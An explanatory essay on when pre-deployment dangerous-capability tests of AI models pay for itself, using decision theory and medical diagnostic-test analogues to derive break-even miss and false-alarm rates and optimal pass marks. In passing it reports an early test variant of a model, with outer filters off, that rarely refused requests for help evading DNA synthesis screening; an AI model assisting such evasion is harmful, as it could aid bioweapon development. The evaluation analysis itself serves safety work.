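# Break-even error rates for pre-deployment AI testing

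## What it means for an AI test to pay for itself

A capability test is a pre-deployment test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as guiding a novice through producing a known pathogen. Large AI developers run these tests, and several have published policies on how they will respond to the results. The tests take time and money, and they can pass a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. A test pays for itself if, after accounting for its errors and the time and money it takes, a developer does better on average by running it and acting on the result than by deciding without it.

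A test's value depends on more than its accuracy. A fairly poor test can be well worth running when the stakes are high and the developer is unsure, but even an excellent test is a waste if the developer would have done the same thing regardless of the result.

### How a result reaches the release decision

In its simplest form, the arrangement is a tripwire. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, described how Google DeepMind uses one. The company lists ways a model might cause severe harm, tests for each, and sets the tests to trigger some time before the capability becomes exploitable. It has committed to putting deployment or security mitigations in place once a test triggers. Phuong added that the link between the tests and the harms they represented was still "very rough".

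In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for everyone, has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser ones. In its *System Card* (2026), the report on testing that accompanied the release, Anthropic judged the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type of weapon.

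For CB-1, Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test. Several of the scores come from an earlier version of the model without the usual harmlessness safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer looks less able than it is. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. In the third test, the model had to design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. It met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, and even the "low concern" level requires all ten. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed CB-1, and treated it as if it had. The model was therefore given a set of protections, including classifiers that monitor exchanges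 in real time and controls on who may be exempt from them.

The CB-2 verdict relied more on people's judgment. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 for how much it helped them, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but still applied the same expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for the previous model, Mythos 5. It had also concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called that judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

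No single score decided either question, so an error rate for a capability test has to cover the whole procedure, from the choice of tasks to the verdict that Anthropic's staff drew from the results. The procedure can have an error rate only if it follows some rule. When Anthropic released the successor models in November and again judged that they had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can begin to work out how often the procedure would let a dangerous model through.

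### The two errors, the prior and the losses

A dangerous model is one that has the capability in question and would cause serious harm if its developer released it without precautions. The miss rate, *m*, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous models that pass the test. The false-alarm rate, *f*, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless models that the test flags.

A single test can make both errors. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic grading in its DNA-screening test may reject some approaches that would work and may pass some designs that would never yield a functioning virus. Rejecting a workable design makes a dangerous model look harmless, and passing an unworkable one makes a harmless model look dangerous. More generally, a test can miss a danger because the model may be capable of more than testers got it to do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying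 Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat the most dangerous thing testers detected a model doing as a lower bound on its dangerous capabilities.

The probability that a model is dangerous, given its test result, depends on these two rates and on the prior, *p*, the probability before testing that the model is dangerous. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, illustrates this with the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing taken during exercise. About 70% of patients with coronary artery disease have an abnormal tracing, and so do about 15% of patients without it. If a patient had a 30% chance of disease beforehand, an abnormal tracing raises it to about 67%. A patient with classic chest pain has a 90% chance beforehand. An abnormal tracing raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it only to 76%. A developer testing the successor to a model that it already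 treats as dangerous is in roughly the same position as the second patient's doctor.

The precaution is the developer's response to an alarm, which may be to withhold the model, delay it, or release it with extra safeguards. Anthropic has recently favored safeguards. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they allow the company to offer Fable to all users.

Three quantities describe what is at stake:

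- *L*, the loss from a missed danger, is the extra harm done when a dangerous model goes out without the precaution. Only the extra harm counts, because precautions leave some risk behind. Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk that remains under its CB-1 protections as low but not negligible.
- *D*, the loss from a needless precaution, is the benefit lost when the developer applies the precaution to a harmless model.
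- *c*, the test cost, is everything the test costs whatever its result, including the delay while it runs.

*D* varies greatly with the precaution. Withholding a harmless model loses nearly all of its benefits, while adding safeguards loses much less. At the launch of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and the affected queries went to a somewhat weaker model instead of going unanswered. Some of those queries were rightly caught, so the share of sessions interrupted needlessly was presumably lower.

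The delay in *c* is hard to measure. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organization got access to OpenAI's model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. The three weeks between access and release count toward *c* only to the extent that OpenAI would otherwise have launched sooner.

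### Three courses of action

A developer with a new model can release it untested, which loses *L* only if the model is dangerous, or apply the precaution untested, which loses *D* only if the model is harmless. It can also test the model, then apply the precaution after an alarm or release the model after a pass. The default action is the better of the two untested options, which is what the developer should do if no test existed.

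Testing a model and acting on the result can end in four ways. Each loss below is measured against the best action for that model, so the only loss from a correct decision is the price of the test.

| The model is | Test result | The developer | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | alarm | applies the precaution | *p* × (1 − *m*) | *c* |
| dangerous | pass | releases the model | *p* × *m* | *L* + *c* |
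| harmless | alarm | applies the precaution | (1 − *p*) × *f* | *D* + *c* |
| harmless | pass | releases the model | (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) | *c* |

The purpose of a test depends on what the developer would do without it. If the developer would otherwise release the model, the test serves to catch danger, and it is worth running if the harm it averts outweighs the false alarms and the cost of running it. If the developer would otherwise apply the precaution, the test serves to identify harmless models that don't need it. Trusting a pass then adds risk, because any dangerous model the test misses can cause harm that the precaution would have prevented. This risk is easy to overlook because people tend to think testing can only add safety.

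Whether a test pays for itself also depends on whether the developer follows the result, and developers do not always do so. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but applied the expanded safeguards anyway, as it would have done after an alarm. The test therefore made no difference to whether those safeguards were applied. It may still have been worthwhile, because an alarm might have led to something stricter, and the results also inform Anthropic's wider assessment of the risk from its models.

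### The value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing evidence before making it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the standard calculation in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Before running a test, an analyst works out the best action for each possible result and what that action would yield on average. The analyst then averages these yields, weighted by the probability of each result, and subtracts the expected yield of the best action without the test. The difference is the value of the test, which is worth running if its value exceeds its cost.

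In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard approached the same quantity by asking how much a firm bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal its competitors' lowest bid. No real test can be worth more than clairvoyance. A perfect capability test, with no misses and no false alarms, would at most remove the expected loss from the default action. If the default is release, that loss is the expected harm from releasing untested. If the default is the precaution, it is the benefit the developer should expect to lose by applying the precaution needlessly. If *c* is greater than this loss, the test isn't worth running, however accurate it is.

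A test whose result could not change the decision is worth nothing, however accurate it is. Physicians' working rule is to order a test only when its result could change the patient's treatment. The patient with classic chest pain still has a 76% chance of disease after a normal tracing, and most physicians would treat him at much lower odds, so the tracing is useless for deciding whether to treat him. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* credits Pauker and Kassirer with the general rule that treatment is worthwhile above some probability of disease, and that a test matters only if its result can move the patient's probability across that threshold.

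Anthropic reasons similarly. For models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. It may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once it has the safeguards for that threshold in place.

SecureBio's assessment, by contrast, clearly changed the model that OpenAI launched. Its testers found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the outer layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The assessment tested safeguards, not capability, and the variants with full production safeguards had always refused such requests, so the update improved a backup layer.

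The claim that information is never worth less than nothing holds only if the decision-maker is free to ignore the result. A developer that has promised in advance to act on its tests, as Google DeepMind did for alarms, has given up some of that freedom, and a bad enough test can then leave it worse off than the default action would have. Companies' capability testing involves a good deal of such commitment, for good reason, since a company under commercial pressure will find excuses to discount an unwelcome alarm. So it makes sense to ask at what error rates acting on the result starts to do harm.

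### Break-even analysis

The direct way to find out whether a test pays for itself is to measure its miss rate, *m*, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, and put them into the calculation. Hardly anyone has done this for capability tests. Testers would need a set of models known to be dangerous to measure *m* and a set known to be harmless to measure *f*, and they would have to establish which models are which by something more reliable than the test itself. Anthropic cannot say with full confidence whether its own model crosses CB-1, so it is hard to see where either set would come from. Bova and colleagues, whose analysis needs a detection rate for each level of danger, accept that quantifying the resulting distribution accurately will usually be challenging.

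Break-even analysis takes *p*, *L*, *D* and *c* as given and finds how high the error rate would have to be to reverse the choice. The break-even miss rate is the miss rate at which testing and following the result does as well as the default action. The break-even false-alarm rate is defined the same way.

Physicians reason similarly about the probability of disease. Some patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, are allergic to the contrast agent that the definitive test requires. Many physicians say they would start such a patient on anticoagulants at a 5 to 10 percent chance of an embolism. A physician with that threshold only needs to be confident that the chance is above 10 percent, and doesn't need to know whether it is 30 or 60 percent.

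A developer needs to know a capability test's error rates only well enough to decide whether to use it. If even the most pessimistic credible estimate of the miss rate is below the break-even point, the developer should test. If even the most optimistic estimate is above it, the developer should take the default action or find a better test. The decision is harder when the plausible range straddles the break-even point. Learning the error rate could then change the decision, so the developer can value a study to measure it in the same way as any other test.

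Calculating a break-even error rate still requires judgment about *p*, *L*, *D* and *c*, and for catastrophic harms the first two are very uncertain. But a developer and a critic who disagree about the prior can each work out a break-even point from their own figures. If the plausible error rates fall on the same side of both points, the developer and critic can still agree on whether to test.

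## Calculating the break-even miss and false-alarm rates

A developer finds the break-even miss rate by comparing the expected loss (the probability-weighted average of what it might lose) from each of its three courses of action. This takes a few lines of algebra, most of which comes from medicine, where doctors face the same choice between treating, testing and doing nothing.

An invented developer has a new model with a 5% chance of being dangerous (*p*). Releasing a dangerous model without the precaution would do $1,000 million of extra harm (*L*), and applying the precaution to a harmless one would lose $20 million of benefits (*D*). The test costs $1 million, including the delay (*c*), and flags 10% of harmless models (*f*). These numbers are round to keep the sums simple and are not estimates. Real values of *L*, *D* and *c* are much harder to obtain.

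### Three expected losses

The expected loss from releasing the model untested is *p* × *L*, which in the example is 5% of $1,000 million, or $50 million.

The expected loss from applying the precaution untested is (1 − *p*) × *D*, or 95% of $20 million, which is $19 million.

Multiplying each of the four losses tabulated earlier by its probability and adding them up gives the expected loss from testing and following the result:

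*p* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D* + *c*

In the example, $1.9 million of this comes from false alarms and $1 million from the test itself. The rest is $50 million times the miss rate.

*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) works through the same three calculations for a doctor. The loss from failing to treat a sick patient replaces *L*, and the loss from treating a healthy one replaces *D*.

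The developer's default action is the precaution, because $19 million is less than $50 million. The default depends only on the prior and the ratio of *L* to *D*. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of disease above which a doctor with no test available should treat as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With *L* for *B* and *D* for *H*, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, well below the developer's prior of 5%.

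Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same uncertainty in both the probability and the losses, which the formula assumes are independent. This mistake is easy to make with catastrophic risks. A dangerous model, as defined earlier, is one that *would* cause serious harm without precautions, so *p* already includes the chance that nobody ever misuses it. If an analyst also reduces *L* to account for that chance, say from $1,000 million to $100 million, this lowers the expected loss of an untested release to $5 million and wrongly changes the default from precaution to release.

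### Solving for the miss rate

If the default is to release the model, testing breaks even when its expected loss equals *p* × *L*:

*p* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D* + *c* = *p* × *L*

Solving for *m* gives

*m* = 1 − [(1 − *p*) × *f* × *D* + *c*] / (*p* × *L*)

If the default is to apply the precaution, the right-hand side of the equation is (1 − *p*) × *D* instead, and the solution is

*m* = [(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *D* − *c*] / (*p* × *L*)

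The numerator is what testing saves before accounting for misses: the benefit of not applying the precaution to harmless models that pass, minus the cost of the test. The denominator is the expected harm if every dangerous model passed the test.

In the example, testing beats releasing without a test at any miss rate below 94.2%, but it beats applying the precaution without a test only below 32.2%. A test has to beat both, so the break-even miss rate is 32.2%. The comparison with the default action always gives the lower figure because the default has the smaller loss. A developer that compared testing only with an untested release would accept a test that missed nine in ten dangerous models, when it would do far better to skip that test and apply the precaution.

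At a miss rate of 30%, testing has an expected loss of $17.9 million, which is $1.1 million better than the default. At 40%, the expected loss is $22.9 million, which is $3.9 million worse than the default. The developer could limit this extra loss to the $1 million it spent on the test by applying the precaution anyway, but only if it is willing to hold back a model that has just passed.

Multiplying *L*, *D* and *c* by the same number doesn't change the break-even point, so the developer can work with relative values. It needs to say how many times worse a missed danger is than a needless precaution (50 times, in the example) and how the test cost compares with either. It doesn't need to put a dollar value on a catastrophe.

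The break-even miss rate depends much more on the prior and on *L*, the loss from a missed danger, than on the test cost or the false-alarm rate. Doubling the test cost lowers it from 32.2% to 30.2%, and eliminating false alarms would raise it only to 36%. Halving the prior to 2.5% raises it to about 66%, and halving *L* raises it to 64.4%. Unfortunately, people also disagree most about the prior and *L*.

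Solving the same equations for *f* gives the break-even false-alarm rate. When the default is the precaution, it is

*f* = 1 − (*p* × *m* × *L* + *c*) / [(1 − *p*) × *D*]

Suppose the test misses 30% of dangerous models. Misses then cost $15 million on average and the test costs $1 million, which leaves $3 million of the default's $19 million for false alarms. Flagging every harmless model would cost $19 million, so the break-even false-alarm rate is 3/19, or 15.8%. When the default is release, the formula is

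*f* = [*p* × (1 − *m*) × *L* − *c*] / [(1 − *p*) × *D*]

### Why higher stakes first raise and then lower the tolerable miss rate

As the harm from a missed danger grows, the tolerable miss rate rises at first before falling. The table varies *L* and holds the other figures in the example fixed, so the expected loss from applying the precaution without testing is $19 million throughout.

| Loss from a missed danger (*L*) | Expected loss if released untested | Default action | Break-even miss rate |
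|---|---|---|---|
| $58 million | $2.9 million | release | 0% |
| $100 million | $5 million | release | 42% |
| $200 million | $10 million | release | 71% |
| $380 million | $19 million | either | 84.7% |
| $1,000 million | $50 million | precaution | 32.2% |
| $10,000 million | $500 million | precaution | 3.2% |

When the default is release, missing a dangerous model is no worse than not testing. To break even, the test must prevent enough losses to cover its own cost and that of its false alarms, which together come to $2.9 million. At *L* = $200 million, that means catching 29% of dangerous models. As *L* grows, each catch is worth more, so the required catch rate falls. If *L* is below $58 million, even a test that caught every dangerous model would not be worth running.

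Once *L* passes $380 million, the developer would apply the precaution if it had no test, so every miss is a harm that testing allowed. Testing still spares harmless models a needless precaution, but this saving is worth $16.1 million after the test cost, regardless of *L*. Because each miss costs more as *L* grows, the tolerable miss rate falls in proportion, and multiplying *L* by ten divides that rate by ten.

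The peak is where the two untested options are equally good. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, show that a medical test is most valuable to patients whose chance of disease is exactly at the treatment threshold. At that point, the test's value before costs is proportional to the Youden index, a measure of accuracy that here equals 1 − *m* − *f*. The index is above zero whenever a test flags a larger share of dangerous models than of harmless ones. At *L* = $380 million, the developer has no reason to prefer either untested option, so almost any information helps. Even a test that missed 80% of dangerous models and falsely flagged 10% of harmless ones would leave the developer $0.9 million better off on average.

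Raising the prior has the same effect as raising the stakes. With *L* back at $1,000 million, the break-even miss rate is about 40% at a prior of 0.5%, 83% at 2%, 32% at 5% and 7% at 20%.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports real thresholds for tuberculosis, which another team inferred from South African clinicians' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV. For a stable hospital patient, a rapid genetic test was worth using if the chance of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, who has more to lose from a missed diagnosis, the range was 0.08% to 23%. So a stable patient with a 5% chance of disease should get neither the test nor treatment, while an unstable patient with the same chance should get the test. At a 50% chance, the stable patient should get the test and the unstable one should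 start treatment immediately.

The same goes for arguments about AI risk. An argument that raises the developer's estimate of *L* from $100 million to $200 million strengthens the case for testing, but one that raises it to $10 billion favors applying the precaution without waiting for a result, unless the developer can find a test that misses fewer than one dangerous model in thirty.

### The Pauker-Kassirer thresholds

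Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the medical version of this calculation in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They took the test's accuracy as known and solved for the probability of disease, which gave them two thresholds. The doctor should test only if the probability falls between them. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

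In the symbols used for AI tests, the testing threshold is the prior at which testing does as well as releasing the model untested:

*p* = (*f* × *D* + *c*) / [*f* × *D* + (1 − *m*) × *L*]

The test-treatment threshold is the prior at which testing does as well as applying the precaution untested:

*p* = [(1 − *f*) × *D* − *c*] / [(1 − *f*) × *D* + *m* × *L*]

Both thresholds come from the equations that gave the break-even miss rates, solved for the prior instead. A miss rate is therefore break-even exactly when it makes one of the thresholds equal to the developer's prior. For a test that misses 30% of dangerous models, the thresholds are 0.43% and 5.35%, and the developer's prior of 5% lies between them, close to the upper one. If the miss rate rises to 32.2%, the test-treatment threshold falls to 5%.

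A doctor uses a test whose accuracy other people have measured, on patients with different chances of disease, so it makes sense to solve for the break-even chance of disease. An AI developer has one model and a prior it has to defend, but nobody knows how accurate its test is. It therefore makes sense for the developer to solve for the test's break-even error rates.

We can solve for the losses instead of the error rates. Böttcher and Felder explain that Vickers and Elkin did this in decision-curve analysis, a 2006 method that takes the probability of disease as given and finds the trade-offs between the benefit and harm of treatment for which a test is worth using. In the example, a test that misses 30% of dangerous models is worth following if *L* is between about $83 million and $1,073 million.

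Böttcher and Felder trace half of the calculation back to 1884, when Peirce worked out the average profit from predicting tornadoes. His formula adds the gain from each tornado correctly predicted and subtracts the loss from each false prediction. This matches the case where the default is to release the AI system. Peirce did not consider the case where the risk is so high that people would take precautions without a forecast. The dangerous forecast is then one of calm weather.

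Medical researchers sometimes solve for accuracy as well. *Targeted test evaluation* describes a framework in which they set the minimum acceptable sensitivity and specificity (1 − *m* and 1 − *f*) before studying a test, based on the consequences of each error and the expected share of patients with the condition. The framework draws on a method from Pepe and colleagues that starts from the probability of disease needed to justify the next step, such as treatment. They suggest inferring that probability from existing practice, such as from how often patients referred for colonoscopy after screening turn out to have cancer or its precursors.

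However, people's stated thresholds may be a poor guide to the losses. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations from the harms of tuberculosis and its treatment put the treatment threshold at around a 2% to 3% chance of disease, but most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation the paper offers is that clinicians count harm they cause by treating as worse than harm they allow by not treating. Similarly, a developer that would not take precautions below a 20% chance of danger is acting as if a missed danger were only four times as bad as a needless precaution, and it may disagree with that ratio when it is stated explicitly.

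### Two conditions on accuracy

Zeng, Chen and Jin (2025), in *How Accurate Should a Medical Test be to Meet Cost-Effectiveness*, set two requirements for a test. It must be accurate enough that acting on each result is the best choice, and it must do enough good, across everyone tested, to cover its cost.

For the AI developer, the condition on actions means that release must be the better choice after a pass, and the precaution the better choice after an alarm. When the default is precaution, the requirement that matters is the one for a pass. The expected harm from dangerous models that pass, *p* × *m* × *L*, must not exceed the benefit of sparing harmless models the precaution, (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *D*. In the example, this holds up to a miss rate of 34.2%. The condition on cost is the break-even formula, which gives a maximum miss rate of 32.2%.

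At a miss rate of 33%, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 1.9%, just below the 2% threshold, so the developer should release the model. The test changes the decision, but it reduces the expected loss by only $0.6 million and costs $1 million. At a miss rate of 40%, a pass leaves the probability at 2.3%. The developer should then apply the precaution whatever the result, so even a free test would be of no use.

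With only two possible actions, any test that meets the cost condition also meets the action condition. In the formulas that Zeng and colleagues give for a test with two results, the action condition is the cost condition with the price of the test set to zero. With more than two actions, a test can meet the cost condition but fail the action condition. For example, a developer might choose between ordinary release, release with safeguards and no release, depending on which of three levels a test assigns to the model. Such a test could do better than the default on average and still lead to the wrong action at one of the levels.

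To keep things simple, Zeng and colleagues assume that the test is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients. If the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are the same for the AI test, the break-even error rate is

(expected loss from the default − *c*) / [*p* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *D*]

In the example, that is 18/69, or 26.1%, so the test has to be right at least 73.9% of the time about both dangerous and harmless models. Zeng and colleagues find that the required accuracy falls and then rises as the share of sick patients grows, because a test has to be more accurate to improve on treating nobody when almost everyone is healthy, or on treating everybody when almost everyone is sick. The tolerable miss rate follows the opposite pattern, rising and then falling.

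The paper's numerical charts are of little use for catastrophic risks. They assume that a wrong treatment decision reduces every patient's health by the same amount, so if treatment is the more expensive option, treating a healthy patient causes a larger total loss than failing to treat a sick one. With a dangerous AI model, a miss causes a larger loss than a false alarm, perhaps by orders of magnitude. The two conditions don't depend on the assumption of equal health losses, so they apply unchanged.

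Zeng and colleagues also arrive at the upper limit on a test's price given by Howard's clairvoyant. For the developer it is $19 million, or $17.1 million if the test never misses but still flags 10% of harmless models. Phelps and Mushlin (1988), in *Focusing Technology Assessment Using Medical Decision Theory*, turned this limit into a two-step procedure. An assessor first assumes the test is perfect and checks whether it would be worth its cost. Studies of its real accuracy are paid for only if it passes this check. The first step needs no evidence about error rates for AI tests either, and the developer's test passes it easily.

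### Kaur's threshold for a clean result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches the same condition by asking how strong the evidence from a clean result must be. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful output, and a clean result means they failed. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result if the risk is elevated divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more the result favors release.

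In Kaur's rule, a developer deploys the model if, given the clean result, the expected cost of deploying an unsafe model is no more than the expected cost of delaying a safe one. The likelihood ratio then has to be no higher than a threshold, τ (the Greek letter tau):

τ = 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

Kaur writes *L* for the loss ratio, which invites confusion with the loss from a missed danger. The symbols translate as follows.

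| Kaur's symbol | Kaur's meaning | Equivalent for a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ and H₀ | elevated risk and acceptable risk | dangerous model and harmless model |
| O₀ | prior odds of elevated risk | *p* / (1 − *p*) |
| *L* | cost of deploying an unsafe model, relative to an unnecessary delay | *L* / *D* |
| Λ₀ | likelihood ratio of a clean result | *m* / (1 − *f*) |
| τ | highest likelihood ratio that justifies deployment | [(1 − *p*) × *D*] / (*p* × *L*) |

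Putting the last two rows together, a pass justifies release if *m* / (1 − *f*) is no more than [(1 − *p*) × *D*] / (*p* × *L*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *f* gives

*m* ≤ [(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *D*] / (*p* × *L*)

This is the break-even miss rate for a developer whose default is precaution, with the test cost set to zero. In the example, the loss ratio is 50 and the prior odds are 1 to 19, so τ is 0.38. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the miss rate can be at most 0.9 × 0.38, or 34.2%. Zeng and colleagues' action condition gives the same limit.

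Kaur's own example is much more demanding. A regulator who thinks an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. With false alarms at 10%, a test would have to miss fewer than 1% of dangerous models. Kaur uses τ mainly to work out how many prompts a red-team test needs for a clean result to meet that threshold.

Leaving out the test cost simplifies the rule and does little harm when tests are cheap relative to what they can save. But the likelihood ratio measures only how much a developer can trust a pass, so a test that passes almost nothing can still have an excellent ratio. Suppose a test missed only 0.3% of dangerous models but flagged 99% of harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio would be 0.3, below the 0.38 threshold. But the test would cost $1 million and have an expected saving of only $0.04 million, because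 so few models would pass and avoid the precaution.

The rule also doesn't help a developer whose default is release. At *L* = $200 million, τ is 1.9, and a clean result from any test better than chance satisfies the rule, correctly, since the developer would have released the model anyway. This developer needs to know whether an *alarm* is strong enough evidence to justify the precaution. To be strong enough, the share of dangerous models that the test flags must be at least 1.9 times the share of harmless ones. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the test can miss up to 81% of dangerous models if it is free, and up to 71% if it costs $1 million.

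## When a stricter pass mark trades misses for false alarms

The break-even miss rate of 32.2% assumes that the test flags 10% of harmless models. On most capability tests, though, the false-alarm rate depends partly on the choice of pass mark. A model passes if it scores below the mark and is flagged otherwise, so a stricter mark is a lower one. Lowering the mark catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. Whether the test is worth running may therefore depend on the pass mark.

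### The error rates a test can reach

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the pair of error rates a test reaches at each pass mark. The horizontal axis gives the share of harmless models the test flags (*f*), and the vertical axis gives the share of dangerous models it flags (1 − *m*). A mark so low that every model fails puts the test in the top right corner, and one so high that every model passes puts it in the bottom left. The curve of a useless test is the diagonal between those corners, because at every mark it flags the same share of dangerous models as of harmless ones.

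The separation index, *d*′ ("d prime"), measures how far the curve rises above the diagonal. It is the gap between the average scores of dangerous and harmless models, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The usual version assumes that both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. At *d*′ = 0, the two distributions coincide. A randomly chosen dangerous model outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 76% of the time at *d*′ = 1 and 92% of the time at *d*′ = 2.

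Under these assumptions, a single pair of error rates determines the whole curve:

*d*′ = *z*(1 − *m*) + *z*(1 − *f*)

Here *z*(*q*) is the point below which a share *q* of a standard normal distribution lies. A test that misses 30% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones has a *d*′ of 1.81.

Kaur uses an invented example to show why the catch rate alone is not enough. One red-team procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, and another succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. Their catch rates are the same, but the first has a *d*′ of 2.56 and the second only 0.25.

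In the running example, testing has an expected loss of $50 million × *m* plus $19 million × *f* plus the $1 million test cost, and the default (applying the precaution untested) has an expected loss of $19 million. Testing therefore breaks even whenever

50*m* + 19*f* = 18

The tolerable miss rate falls linearly as the false alarm rate rises. If the test flags 68% of harmless models instead of 10%, the tolerable miss rate falls from 32.2% to about 10%.

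Reading the two break-even rates separately can lead to accepting a bad test. A test with 32% misses and 15% false alarms is within both limits calculated earlier (32.2% and 15.8%), but its expected loss is $19.85 million, which is worse than the default.

It can also lead a developer to reject a good test. Suppose a test has a *d*′ of 1 and its pass mark allows 10% false alarms. It then misses 61% of dangerous models, nearly twice the limit, and has an expected loss of $33.4 million. The same test beats the default at a much lower pass mark, but the developer might reasonably conclude from these figures that it is hopeless.

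### The best pass mark

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, takes the condition for the best cutoff from signal detection theory, which studies how to make decisions from noisy evidence. In the symbols used for AI tests, the condition is

likelihood ratio at the pass mark = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*D* / *L*)

The likelihood ratio on the left measures how much more common that exact score is among dangerous models than among harmless ones. The right side is the prior odds that the model is harmless, multiplied by the ratio of the two error costs. In the example, the right side is 19 × 1/50, or 0.38. Kaur's threshold τ has the same value, but it applies to a pass as a whole, while this condition applies to a score exactly at the mark.

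To see why the condition holds, suppose the developer lowers the mark slightly. The test now also flags the few models that scored just below the old mark. This is an improvement if those models are likely enough to be dangerous to justify the precaution, which in the example means a chance above 1 in 51. The developer should keep lowering the mark until a model that scores exactly at the mark has a 1 in 51 chance of being dangerous.

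With two normal distributions of equal spread, the best pass mark is

*d*′/2 + ln(0.38)/*d*′

standard deviations above the average score of a harmless model. At *d*′ = 1 this is −0.47, so the mark is *below* the average harmless score. The test misses 7% of dangerous models and flags 68% of harmless ones. Misses then cost $3.6 million on average, false alarms cost $12.9 million and the test costs $1 million. The total is $17.5 million, or $1.5 million better than the default.

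The table gives the best pass mark's results for tests of different quality.

| Separation (*d*′) | Misses | False alarms | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 95% | $19.8 million |
| 0.75 | 5% | 82% | $19.0 million |
| 1 | 7% | 68% | $17.5 million |
| 1.5 | 8% | 46% | $13.8 million |
| 2 | 7% | 30% | $10.2 million |
| 3 | 3% | 12% | $5.0 million |

Testing stops being worthwhile when *d*′ falls to about 0.75, where a dangerous model outscores a harmless one 70% of the time. The worst test in the table also has the lowest miss rate, because at its best pass mark it flags nearly every model. A developer that reports a very low miss rate without a false-alarm rate therefore reveals little about how good its test is.

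Choosing the pass mark well can matter more than small improvements to the test. The test that misses 30% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones saves $1.1 million compared with the default. At its best pass mark, the same test would miss about 8% of dangerous models, flag 36% of harmless ones and save $7.5 million.

The best pass mark also depends on the prior probability that a model is dangerous. In *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, the US National Academies apply the condition to a hypothetical cancer-screening test, in which a patient loses half a year of life from a missed cancer and a twentieth of a year from a false alarm. If 10% of the people screened have the disease, the best cutoff misses 20% of cases and flags 17% of healthy people. If only 1% have it, the best cutoff for the same test misses 58% and flags 1%. A developer that thinks each new model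 is more likely to be dangerous than the last should therefore keep tightening its pass mark, even if the test hasn't changed.

A developer can't avoid these judgments by choosing a mark that looks neutral, such as the one that maximizes the Youden index, 1 − *m* − *f*. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that any cutoff is optimal for some weighting of misses against false alarms, whether or not anyone intended it. The weighting implied by the Youden index depends on how common the disease is. If 25% of patients are sick, one missed patient counts as much as three false alarms, and if 75% are sick, the weighting is reversed.

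At the AI developer's prior of 5%, choosing the pass mark that maximizes the Youden index amounts to treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but the developer's own figure is 50. With a *d*′ of 1, this mark gives 31% misses and 31% false alarms. The expected loss is $22.3 million, so this apparently neutral choice makes the test worse than no test. The mark that allows 10% false alarms is even further from the developer's figure, because it would be right only if a miss were about 9 times as bad as a false alarm.

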